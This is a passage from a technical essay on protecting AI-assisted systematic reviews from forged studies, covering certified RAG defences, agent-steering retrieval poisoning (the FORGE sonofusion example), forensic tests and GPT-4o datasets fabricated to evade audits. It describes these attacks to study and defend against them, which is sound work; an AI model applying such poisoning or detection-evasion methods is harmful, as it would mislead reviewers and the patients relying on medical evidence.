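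Adding or removing one example changes only one group and therefore at most one vote. The hash function must depend only on the example itself, since otherwise a false example could move honest ones into different groups. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could certify the result against more than 500 false examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

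The same arithmetic applies to a model that reads ten passages separately. Suppose seven passages support one answer and three support another. The table shows the worst case as the adversary replaces or adds passages.

| False passages | Votes if they replace honest ones | Votes if they are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| 1 | 6 to 4 | 7 to 4 |
| 2 | 5 to 5 | 7 to 5 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 7 to 6 |
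| 4 | 3 to 7 | 7 to 7 |

When ten passages vote 7 to 3 for an answer, replacing two of them can produce a tie, so the certificate covers one replacement or three additions. A reviewer who sees this vote can also reason backwards, using a deletion certificate. If at most three of the ten passages are false, removing them leaves at least four votes for the winner and at most three for the other answer.

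### Combining answers written in free text

Votes are easy to count when answers come from a fixed list, but a model can word the same answer differently, writing "Everest" after reading one passage and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" after another. Xiang, Wu and colleagues addressed this problem with RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defence against corrupted retrieval to come with a certificate (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024). The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. A program then combines the answers in one of two ways.

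The keyword version counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones. Each passage can raise a keyword's count by only one, however often it repeats the word. The model then writes the final answer from the common keywords without seeing the passages again.

The other version combines the answers word by word. At each step, a program adds up the probabilities that the separate readings give each possible next word. Every probability is between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of any one passage. If the leading word is not far enough ahead, the system can use the word the model would have chosen without any passages.

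A program certifies a keyword answer against m false passages by first sorting the keywords into three groups: those that will be kept whatever the adversary does, those that would be dropped even with m extra votes, and those whose inclusion could depend on the adversary. It then generates an answer for every combination of keywords in the third group and records the worst score. If that group has more than about 15 keywords, the program treats the answer as uncertified. Otherwise, the worst score is a guaranteed minimum for any m injected passages, whatever their text or rank, even if the adversary knows the whole system.

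Search systems usually return a fixed number of results, so an injected passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. The number of injections the certificate covers therefore depends on which answer the lowest-ranked passages support. In the ten-passage example, the certificate covers only one injection if the bottom two passages support the majority answer, but four if the bottom three are the three that disagree with it.

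Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of a set of news questions correctly, and it had certified correct answers for 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certified answers. Against actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the adversary's success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one false passage in ten, using models that are now old.

The 38% is a benchmark score, calculated from passages known to be honest and a known correct answer, neither of which an agent has when working on a new question. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, also object that RobustRAG needs many passages that each answer the question alone.

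This is a serious limitation for evidence synthesis because one trial rarely settles a review question. In the earlier example of 13 genuine trials with a true effect of 0.20, an ordinary pooled test had a 95% chance of detecting the benefit. Each trial alone had only about a 17% chance, so a vote on whether the trials found a significant benefit would almost always go against the treatment.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

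*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) selects documents that agree with one another. The language model first answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents if two sets are the same size. Finally, the language model reads the selected documents together and writes the answer.

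If the second model makes no mistakes and honest documents outnumber false ones, the selected set contains exactly the honest documents. This assumes that honest documents don't contradict one another and that false documents always contradict honest ones.

The main theorem allows for mistakes. Let k be the number of documents and h the number of honest ones. Let a be the chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers, and b the chance of missing one between an honest answer and a false one. At most a fifth of the documents may be false, and the error rates must satisfy

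a < μ/h

b < ((1 − μ)h − 1) / ((1 + δ)eh)

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant below ½ and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. When k is large enough, the chance of selecting any false document then falls exponentially as k grows.

These conditions are strict. With ten documents, two of them false, a must be below 6.25% even for the most generous μ, and b must then be below about 14%. With 20 documents, a must be below about 3%. The theorem applies only to long lists, but a longer list also lowers the permitted rate of mistakes between honest answers. The comparison model that Shen and colleagues chose scores about 91% on a standard test of whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores give little reason to assume that the conditions hold, although the error rates on these tests are not the same as a and b.

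The method still worked well in practice. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained text meant to control the model. The first three result columns give accuracy on factual questions, and the last three give a score out of 100 for written biographies.

| Method | Questions, no attack | False document ranked first | Ranked last | Biographies, no attack | False document ranked first | Ranked last |
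|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG performs as well as the ordinary system when there is no attack, and its performance drops only slightly under attack. RobustRAG is similarly stable but produces worse biographies, probably because a list of keywords loses too much detail.

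ReliabilityRAG was less robust when the false document ranked first. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have decades of practice keeping manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues avoided relying on rank because an adversary can manipulate it. Their caution seems wiser for scientific databases, where a forged abstract can closely match a published review question.

Honest trials also disagree more than honest answers to factual questions do. In the eight-trial example, six trials found a significant benefit and two did not. Even without an adversary, a filter that treated these findings as contradictory would drop the two non-significant trials and raise the fixed-effect estimate from 0.28 to 0.34.

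### Majorities of fragments and of subsets

RAGPart, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, protects the search step. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that a program can compare texts. RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings of every possible combination of s fragments. It runs a separate search with each set of averages and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

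The method targets irrelevant documents that an adversary has made easier to find by inserting a little text. Suppose that n of a document's fragments contain such text, and that a set of fragments misleads the search only if it includes at least two of them. One such document can't win a majority if

C(N, s) − C(N − n, s) − n × C(N − n, s − 1) < ½ C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s fragments from N. With five fragments in sets of three, two altered fragments affect three of the ten sets, so the condition holds. Three altered fragments affect seven sets, so it fails.

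Even when the condition holds, the usual guarantee for partition voting covers only a single winner, but a search returns several documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a false document can still appear often enough to be included in the results without ever ranking first. Returning only one document would restore the guarantee but make the search much less useful.

With one search model, RAGPart cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 81% to 7%, but it also cut the share of ordinary searches that found at least one relevant document from 94% to 76%. With another search model, that share fell from 55% to 18%. Such losses would be hard to accept in a systematic review, which is supposed to find every eligible study. Pathmanathan and colleagues also point out that RAGPart can't stop false documents that are naturally on topic, which a forged trial of the drug under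 review would be.

PRA-RAG votes among subsets of the retrieved texts. It takes every group of three from eight texts, for example, and represents each of the 56 groups as a point in embedding space. It then chooses the group with more than half of the points in the smallest surrounding ball, averages the embeddings of the texts in that group, and passes the result to the language model. With K texts in groups of n and m false texts, the certificate requires

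C(K − m, n) > ½ C(K, n)

so that most groups contain no false text. With eight texts in groups of three, one false text leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20. The certificate therefore covers one false text in eight.

PRA-RAG certifies a maximum angle between the embeddings it selects with and without the false texts. Under attack, the average bounds ranged from about 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, dataset and attack. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a similarity of zero, so these bounds allow very large changes in meaning. No theorem connects the angle to whether the answer is correct.

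Tan and colleagues state that certification holds even when honest and false texts have very similar embeddings. In their appendix, however, they assume a gap between clean groups and groups with a false text, and explain that no geometric method can guarantee a clean choice without this gap. A false trial report written in the same style as the honest ones could easily close it.

The measured results are better than the certificate suggests. In the test where one false text cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61% to 26%, PRA-RAG kept accuracy at about 60%, and the adversary's answer appeared in 1% of cases. On harder questions that required combining several facts, accuracy fell from 49% to 37% under attack. Another experiment used 20 texts, four of them false, which violates the certificate's condition for every group size that Tan and colleagues tried. The adversary succeeded in at most 3%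 of cases, and the certificate can't explain this low rate. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with about 27 for RobustRAG.

### An assumed number of false texts and a possibly wrong majority

Each of these certificates depends on an assumption about how many false texts reach the list, and none of them limits that number. In the ten-passage example, an adversary who replaces three of the majority's passages wins the vote outright.

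A certificate also doesn't show that the majority is right. Publication bias, for example, could produce a very secure majority for a benefit that doesn't exist.

A reviewer can't tell from agreement whether the sources are honest, either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector that flags a set of documents when the same influential words recur across them. It wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary honest sets, but 39% of honest sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer. The second figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models.

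### When early reading guides later searches

Many research agents repeatedly search, read documents and write follow-up questions. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *FORGE* that false documents can steer this process. They planted up to five documents per question, each arguing for one step of a false story and building on the others. In one example, the story was that mainstream approaches to nuclear fusion had failed and that a fringe method, sonofusion, was taking over. An agent that reads these documents may add sonofusion to its research plan, which makes its next search more likely to return the false documents.

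Pan and colleagues measured the damage by extracting 30 claims from each final report and calculating the share that matched the planted documents, giving more weight to claims about causes and overall interpretation. To separate the effect of the research plan from that of the search results, they took plans from runs with one or five planted documents and gave each plan search results containing one or five.

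| Source of the research plan | One planted document in the search | Five planted documents in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Adding four more false documents to the search made no difference with the less contaminated plan. Switching to the more contaminated plan did more damage, even with only one false document in the search.

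This breaks the fixed-budget assumption, because the adversary plants five documents in total but can influence which questions the agent asks. A follow-up question that only the false documents address may return mostly those documents, and a certificate that covers one false text in ten would then not apply.

Deletion certificates fail too, because deleting the false documents afterwards doesn't bring back the honest studies that the agent would otherwise have found.

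Pan and colleagues propose a defence, Root Query Anchoring, that repeats the original question whenever the agent plans subtasks or writes follow-up questions. On ten questions, it reduced the contamination score from 38.5% to 18.3% and raised a separate measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62. Three other defences left contamination between 23.9% and 29.3%. Anchoring adds little overhead and is worth using, but it provides no guarantee. Pan and colleagues note that an adversary could word false documents to match the original question. The experiment simulated competition with real web pages but did not model website authority or spam filters, so the attack may be weaker on the live web.

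A systematic review can go further by fixing all its search queries before the agent reads any study. False studies can still appear in the results, but they can't change the queries.

### Separate extraction and pooling by code

Combining fixed searches with isolated reading gives a design to which the statistical guarantees apply again:

1. Before the agent reads any study, the reviewer fixes the search queries, eligibility rules, outcome and pooling method.
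2. A fresh model session receives these rules and one study. It has no access to the other studies, to notes from earlier sessions or to the web.
3. The model fills in fixed fields, such as the number of participants, mean and standard deviation in each group, and records where each number appears. Code rejects entries of the wrong type or outside a plausible range.
4. Code calculates each study's effect and standard error, then applies a robust method such as the equal-weight median or a deletion certificate.

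Having the model read each study in a separate session is like Deep Partition Aggregation with one study in each group. A false study can put any plausible number in its own row but can't change other rows. Text aimed at controlling the model affects only the session in which the model reads it. None of the papers on the RAG defences tests this design on numerical results, so its accuracy in practice is unknown.

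The guarantee applies to the numbers that the model extracts, which may be wrong even for honest studies. otto-SR extracted 93.1% of data points correctly. If each trial needs six numbers and errors are independent, only about 65% of trials would have all six correct. Many errors may be small, and the adversary can't influence the errors in data from honest studies, but a second extraction by a different model would be a sensible check.

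### Remaining gaps and costs

A well-written forgery can still meet the eligibility rules under this design, but judging each study alone stops one study from discrediting another. Some decisions still require comparing studies, such as whether two reports describe the same trial. If a forged follow-up report overwrites a genuine trial's results during that comparison, only the weaker bounds for replaced studies apply. Code can match reports by registration number, but a person should settle any conflict between them.

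Injected studies can still influence planning if the agent can change the outcome being studied, add subgroups or run new searches after reading the studies. An unexpected finding may justify another search, but the agent should report the results of that search separately from the certified analysis.

The guarantee can also fail in the prose summary. The model that writes it should receive the table and calculated results rather than the papers, and code should insert the main estimate and its interval. Code can also check that every number in the summary matches the results, but it can't easily check whether a phrase such as "clear benefit" is justified. If the model needs the papers to describe side effects or patients' experiences, the guarantee doesn't cover those passages.

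Reading each study separately needs at least one model call per study, which is slower than a single prompt but probably practical for a review. A more serious drawback is that the model can no longer detect when two papers contain the same table or when one trial's results are implausible compared with the others. The provenance audit relied heavily on such comparisons. A separate session could make them and send warnings to a person, without permission to change or delete any row.

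Fixed fields also leave out information the reviewer didn't anticipate. For example, if a trial reports medians instead of means, the review loses that trial's data unless there are extra fields and a conversion rule. Reviews of qualitative research fit the design poorly, because their findings are mostly text and there may be no number to pool.

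## Can screening keep the number of injected studies small?

Every guarantee so far holds only up to some number of false studies, m. Reviewers can't determine m from the pooled results, so they need some other reason to believe it is small. Screening studies for trustworthiness lowers the number of false ones on average, but it sets no upper limit, because forgeries from one source tend to pass or fail together. Rules that make each additional forgery require substantial money or effort come closer to setting a limit.

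### The INSPECT-SR checks

INSPECT-SR is a tool for judging whether a randomised trial's data are trustworthy. It gained Cochrane's backing, with formal endorsement in October 2025, according to Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, set out its 21 checks in four domains:

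| Domain | Number of checks | Examples of what the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | Retractions of this trial or of others by the same team |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Late or missing registration, implausibly fast recruitment |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied tables, manipulated images |
| Results | 11 | Impossible averages, implausible dropout numbers, wrong statistics |

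The reviewer rates each domain as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The overall rating is normally at least as severe as the worst domain rating, but no formula converts the answers into a rating. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each trial independently before anyone extracts its data. Reviewers should exclude trials that raise serious concerns and run the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns.

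The checks rest more on expert opinion than on measured performance. In *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* (2024), 71 people with experience of suspect studies saw 102 possible checks and proposed 14 more. The researchers later narrowed the list to 69, partly by trying the checks on 50 Cochrane reviews. In the final round of another survey, with 134 participants, 29 checks met the threshold, which was a usefulness score of at least 7 out of 9 from at least 80% of participants. Experts then met and settled on 21. Forty people tested the draft tool and took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

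None of these stages measured the share of false trials the tool catches. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against judging its accuracy by retractions, because journals retract somewhat arbitrarily. Their warning is fair, but a reviewer choosing m after screening needs to know how many false trials the screen misses.

### Cochrane's policy, registration and raw data

Cochrane introduced its policy on problematic studies in *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021), partly because journals can take years to retract a paper. Reviewers must list retracted studies as excluded. If a study looks doubtful but its journal has not retracted it, Cochrane advises reviewers to alert the journal and apply a tool such as INSPECT-SR. Cochrane also labels retracted trials in CENTRAL, its database of trial reports, and is adding notices to published reviews that included them. It has not set a threshold for withdrawing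 such a review, and suggestions ranged from 15% of the data coming from a retracted study to more than half.

Reviewers can also set a doubtful trial aside without rejecting it. In *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion*, Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic contacted trial authors at least twice when they needed more information, then labelled any trial that still failed a question "awaiting classification". This removed trials from 14 of 18 Cochrane reviews. The label keeps a forgery out of the pooled estimate, just as exclusion would, and honest authors can still supply the missing information later.

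A reviewer can check whether a trial was prospectively registered, meaning that its plan was entered in a public registry before recruitment began. Registration commits a forger to an outcome and a planned sample size, which leaves less freedom to choose the claimed standard error later. But it doesn't prove that the trial took place.

Strict screening rules remove many studies. Weibel, Popp and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and managing problematic trials*, included prospective registration among six criteria for a Cochrane review of ivermectin. Together, the criteria excluded more than 40% of the studies in the review's first update.

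With individual participant data, the spreadsheet with a row for every patient, reviewers can inspect a trial more closely, as in Carlisle's audit. Asking for the spreadsheet also separates teams that can produce data from those that can't or won't. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a fertility treatment, the reviewers obtained data for eight trials and excluded one of them because of its authors' history of retractions. They received no data for another 14 trials that had full papers, and all 14 failed a trustworthiness checklist called TRACT, mostly over registration, sample size or the primary outcome.

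That pattern could mean that untrustworthy teams withhold their data or that the checklist disadvantages older and poorly documented trials, but only seven trials remained either way.

### Three forensic tests

GRIM tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Suppose 25 patients rate their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the paper reports an average of 3.47:

1. Multiply the average by the number of patients: 3.47 × 25 = 86.75.
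2. The true total must be a whole number, so try the nearest two, 86 and 87.
3. Divide each by 25. The results are 3.44 and 3.48, so an average of 3.47 is impossible.

With 25 patients, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so an average invented at random has a 75% chance of failing the GRIM test. With 50 patients the chance is 50%, and with 100 or more it is zero. Each tuned study in the ten-trial example claims about 400 participants, or 200 per group. Samples that large give a forged study its weight in the pool and also prevent GRIM from exposing its averages.

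The test of baseline p-values uses the table that describes participants at the start of a trial. For each characteristic, such as age, a reviewer uses the average, standard deviation and number of people in each group to calculate a p-value for the difference between groups. If the trial assigned people at random, these differences are due to chance and the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who invents the table may make the groups too similar, which pushes the p-values towards 1. With five independent characteristics, all five p-values would be above 0.9 by chance in only one trial in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

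In real patients, characteristics such as height and weight are often related, so simply multiplying their p-values can exaggerate the evidence. Rounding also distorts p-values calculated from a published table. In a commentary on a trial of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, the critic calculated the p-values by analysis of variance and asked an independent statistician to verify the findings by simulation.

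Mo and colleagues cite an analysis of 5,087 trials in which a strict version of the baseline test flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. It also identified three authors with multiple retractions. However, the baseline test missed most of the trials with false data in Carlisle's audit.

The program statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics reported with them. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.10 with 38 degrees of freedom, the p-value should be about 0.04, so a reported value of 0.01 is an error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a study that applied statcheck to about 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Most of these inconsistencies are probably honest mistakes, so an agent that excluded every paper with one would discard much honest research.

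All three tests work best against people who make up summary numbers directly. As Mo and colleagues point out, GRIM and statcheck find nothing wrong when a fabricator invents plausible patient data and calculates the statistics correctly. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on AI-fabricated tables, makes a similar point about papers written entirely by a language model.

### How well people and AI systems apply the checks

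Trained people often disagree when they screen studies. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) presents INSPECT-AI, a tool that gathers evidence for four of the 21 INSPECT-SR checks and suggests an answer to each. Of 22 papers that more than one person assessed, 16 received the same overall rating every time. Reviewers agreed on registration in only 8 of 18 cases, because judging whether the dates are acceptable often takes expert knowledge.

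The reviewers' final answers matched INSPECT-AI's suggestions 86.4% of the time. This probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because reviewers saw the suggestions before answering. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some accepted its answer on retractions without making the required check of the publisher's website. The tool also confused a trial author with a computer engineer of the same name whose paper had been retracted. But it costs under $0.10 for each additional paper.

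Forensic tests need exact numbers, which AI systems can extract incorrectly. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes an AI system that grades the quality of published studies using the paper, its registration and other documents. The information the system extracted matched expert labels for 91% of items in trial protocols, but for only 63% of confidence intervals and 62% of percentages in results papers. This was partly because many passages contained several numbers, so the right answer was not always clear. One misread digit can make a genuine trial fail GRIM, so an agent should check the number against the paper before acting on a failure.

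Quality screening can even raise the contamination fraction, because many honest trials have small samples or incomplete registrations, whereas a forger can describe a large, well-planned trial. Kurate ruled out 2,287 of 4,347 papers as supporting evidence, including 72 of the 280 it had graded A. If a screen removed half of 20 honest studies and none of 5 forgeries, the contamination fraction would rise from 20% to 33%.

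Language models can miss problems in studies or report too many, depending on the task. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested them on a standard checklist for reporting trials. The best models agreed only fairly well with experts (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most accurately identified items that met the standard, but they were poor at spotting items that didn't. When Thelwall gave three open models the full text of published articles and asked about "clear errors", all three reported such errors in most articles, and one did so in almost all. The models in both experiments are no longer current, but a screen built on a newer model still needs testing on both genuine and false studies.

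### Machine-made patient data

In 2023, Taloni and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could fabricate a medical dataset to support a false conclusion. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, then measured how well forensic analysis detects such data. They used GPT-4o to make 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. The datasets failed 103 of 304 tests (33.9%), with flaws such as miscalculated ages.

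The team then made 12 more datasets with a version of the model instructed to avoid such flaws. These failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the 12 passed the whole analysis as authentic. The analysis found signs of fabrication in the other eight (67%). All 24 datasets were fabricated, so the experiment can't show how often the analysis would wrongly flag genuine data. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones probably leave fewer signs of fabrication.

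Artificial records made for legitimate research can closely match real averages. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three language models summary statistics for 12 variables from 1,000 real hip-fracture patients, and each model produced 1,000 artificial records. One model's records differed from the real averages by a mean of 0.164 standard deviations, and another's by 0.027. Matching the averages was easy because the models had received them, and Momosaki and colleagues caution that statistical similarity doesn't make data clinically valid.

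Images can also be faked convincingly. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026), an article on materials science, cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones. They were right 40% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

A spreadsheet is therefore weaker evidence than it was when forging one took skill and time. Reviewers should still ask for it, because many forgers won't have prepared one, but they also need someone other than the trial's authors to confirm that the patients existed.

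### When forgeries pass or fail together

Suppose a review has 20 honest and 5 injected studies, so the injected fraction ε is 0.20, and a screen removes 70% of the injected studies and 10% of the honest ones. These rates are slightly worse than those the provenance audit achieved on doctored datasets that were not designed to pass it. On average, 18 honest and 1.5 injected studies remain, and ε falls to 1.5/19.5, or about 0.08.

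The number of forgeries that pass can vary much more around that average if they are related. If the five are unrelated, each has an independent 30% chance of passing. If they share an origin, such as one author, template or fabricated dataset, they may all have the same strengths and weaknesses, and in the extreme case either all five pass or none do.

| False studies that pass | ε with 18 honest studies left | Chance if unrelated | Chance if they pass or fail together |
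|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 36% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 31% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 13% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 3% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 30% |

A reviewer who sets m to 3 after screening has set it too low about 3% of the time if the forgeries are unrelated, and 30% of the time if they are linked. In the linked cases where 3 is too low, ε is about 0.22, higher than before the screen, because the screen removed two honest studies and no false ones. The formula for large pools then gives a largest bias of 0.36σ for the median, compared with 0.32σ without screening.

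A reviewer who suspects that the forgeries have a common source and wants to be right 95% of the time would still have to keep m at 5, as if there had been no screening. A second check helps only if it looks for different weaknesses, because two AI models that judge the same text may accept the same forgeries.

A shared origin can also help the reviewer if it is visible. INSPECT-SR includes a check for concerns about a team's other studies. Suppose each of the five forgeries has an independent 70% chance of detection, and the reviewer sets aside all five after finding one. The chance that all five stay in the review is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But a genuine trial could be excluded because of a colleague's misconduct, or because a program confused two people with the same name.

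### Caps by group and the cost of a forgery

The reviewer can also limit how much any one source contributes by combining all the trials from one research group into a single result, with no more weight than one ordinary trial. The injection budget m is then the number of groups instead of studies. In the ten-trial example, three tuned studies from one group would enter as a single result of 0.30. If the honest trials come from ten separate groups, the equally weighted mean is 0.027, compared with 0.069 when the three studies are counted separately. The median stays at 0.

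The cap wastes information when a productive group is honest. Suppose one group ran 11 of 20 equally precise trials and nine other groups ran one each. Counting each group once increases the standard error of the pooled mean by about 35%. Capping by funder could waste even more information, because a drug's manufacturer often pays for most of its trials.

More seriously, an adversary can pose as several unrelated groups. Fakes from one paper mill, for example, may have no authors in common. Names are also hard to match. Markovic and colleagues could not link 109 of the 875 authors in their database (12.5%) to a standard index of researchers. Cochrane now requires the corresponding author of each new review to provide an ORCID iD, a personal identifier for researchers. Requiring one from trial authors would not stop a determined forger, because people can register for one themselves.

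A cap by site is harder to get around if the reviewer can confirm with each hospital that the trial happened there. This is one way to get attested data, meaning data whose origin an independent party vouches for. A hospital might also compare a sample of the spreadsheet with its own records, or an instrument might digitally sign each file when creating it. An adversary would then need help from inside the hospital, or control of the instrument, for every additional source.

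If each forgery costs at least c and the adversary can spend at most B, then

m ≤ B/c

For example, an adversary with $50,000 could place 50 forgeries at $1,000 each, but only two if attestation raised the cost to $20,000. These prices are hypothetical, and reviewers rarely know B, but they can still use the formula in reverse. If a conclusion survives the removal of any three sources, a reviewer can ask whether somebody would pay for four. For a profitable drug, somebody may well pay, so price alone is a weak limit. Attestation also has to apply to every study in the main analysis, since an adversary will otherwise inject studies by the cheapest route.

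### Continually updated evidence databases

A University of Cambridge group has proposed changing where reviewers get their studies. The university's summary of the group's 2025 comment in *Nature* describes a decentralised network of "living evidence databases" that would continually gather and screen papers, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results. Madhavapeddy (2025), a co-author of the proposal, adds in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* that people would remain involved and that governments, especially in the Global South, should be able to build their own national data libraries.

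The main benefit of a shared database would be speed, because it could update every affected result at once after someone discovers a false study. It could also store the outcome of each check, so reviewers would not have to repeat 45 minutes of work on the same trial.

The network would not limit the number of undiscovered false studies. If all the databases used the same screening model, one forgery that passed it could enter every review on the topic, and one false alarm could remove a genuine trial from every database. Databases that screen independently would sometimes disagree, and reviewers could use those disagreements to choose which studies to examine. Automatic removal also gives an adversary a reason to falsely accuse genuine trials, so a person should confirm each removal and the database should publicly record the reason.

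### The burden on small and poorly funded teams

Large institutions can meet the demands of these safeguards more easily than small ones. A small hospital may have no data manager, no budget for an audit and no staff to answer repeated requests. Mo and colleagues warn that the tools and expertise for screening are unevenly distributed, and that integrity rankings already concentrate penalties in low- and middle-income countries. When someone suggested that INSPECT-SR include a check on a study's country, the team called it contentious, and the final tool doesn't include it.

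Wilkinson and colleagues reply that applying published criteria to every trial is fairer than the private, inconsistent judgements reviewers made before. In their guidance, they also caution against penalising trials that recruit fewer people than planned, and recommend contacting authors to resolve doubts. Mo and colleagues argue that screening should be a shared public service, so that access doesn't depend on a publisher's or university's budget. The same reasoning supports paying for audits centrally, for example by having funders check a random sample of trials in every country.

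Capping each research group's influence is easier to defend as fair to small teams, because a cap reduces the influence of large groups with many trials and doesn't affect a team with only one. Requiring attested data is harder on small teams, but exempting them would let forgers avoid the requirement by claiming to be a small team. A workable compromise is to run the main analysis on studies that meet the attestation standard and a second analysis on all eligible studies, listing the missing documents beside each trial. If the results disagree, the reviewer can pay to verify the unattested trials that cause the difference before drawing a conclusion.

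## Which guarantees survive an adversary who adapts?

The equal-weight median and the deletion certificate hold even against an adversary who knows every honest study and the defence, because their bounds cover every possible set of m false studies. Neither holds for long if the adversary can keep adding false studies. Outlier checks, screening and provenance audits depend on false studies looking different from honest ones, so they are weakest against an adversary who knows which differences they test for.

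An adversary can adapt to the honest studies, to the defence, or to the results that a review publishes over time. A defence can withstand one kind of adaptation and fail against another.

### Knowing the honest studies

An oblivious adversary chooses the false studies without seeing the honest ones, and an adaptive adversary sees them first. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe the difference as the order of two conditions:

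- Oblivious: for every choice of false data, the method succeeds with high probability over the honest data.
- Adaptive: with high probability over the honest data, the method succeeds for every choice of false data.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a test accepts a series of coin tosses only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Someone who adds tosses without seeing the series can hardly change the chance of acceptance when the series is long, but someone who sees it first can add exactly the number of heads needed to pass.

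Pooled estimates are less fragile, so seeing the honest studies helps the adversary less. In the ten-trial example, the forged trial has about 4,400 people and a standard error of 0.03. If the adversary has to publish it before the honest results are out, claiming an effect of 0.07 makes the fixed-effect result significant about 64% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% takes a claimed effect of about 0.09. An adversary who has seen the honest results can choose the smallest effect that works.

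An adversary who sees the honest studies can't make the worst case any worse for the median or the deletion certificate, because both guarantees already hold for any false results.

### Why the equivalence theorem gives little help

Blanc and colleagues proved that, when the adversary can only add data, any method that withstands an oblivious adversary can be turned into one that withstands an adaptive adversary. The reviewer collects a much larger sample than the method needs, lets the adversary add false data to it, draws a random subsample and runs the original method on that. The adversary can't tailor the false data to the subsample because they don't know which items will be drawn.

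Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to adversaries who remove or alter data. If the original method needs n observations, the new one needs at most a constant times

n⁴ (ln d)² / ε²·ε²

observations, that is, n⁴(ln d)² divided by the fourth power of ε. In this formula, ε is the permitted difference in the method's behaviour, not the contamination fraction, and d is the number of values to which the adversary can change an observation. For additions alone, the earlier bound is a constant times n⁴ log|X| / ε², where |X| is the number of possible values.

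These bounds require far more studies than any review includes. Suppose a method needs ten studies, each result can take 400 values, and the permitted difference is 0.1. If we ignore the unspecified constants, the bound for additions is about 6 million studies, and the general bound is about 3.6 billion. The bounds may be much larger than necessary, but a reviewer can't commission even ten more honest trials.

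Subsampling the studies already in the pool can do harm. With ten honest and three false studies, the false ones cannot control the median of all 13. If the reviewer draws five at random, there is a 3.5% chance that the sample includes all three false studies, which then form a majority. The smaller sample also makes the standard error of an equally weighted mean about 61% larger.

Blanc and colleagues have a second result, which needs no subsampling and covers methods that use the data only through averages of bounded quantities, such as the share of studies with an effect above 0.10. Their bound implies that, with about 150 studies, an adaptive adversary has at most a 5% chance of pushing such a share more than 10 percentage points beyond what the best oblivious adversary could achieve on average. A median depends on such shares, so the result is relevant to large reviews, but few medical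 reviews include that many studies.

The cost of adaptivity depends on the question:

- When the task is to decide between two known distributions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that both adversaries require similar sample sizes, after a small adjustment to the contamination fraction.
- When the task is to estimate how many values a distribution can take, and the adversary removes data, Blanc and Valiant prove that the required sample grows from about n to about n².
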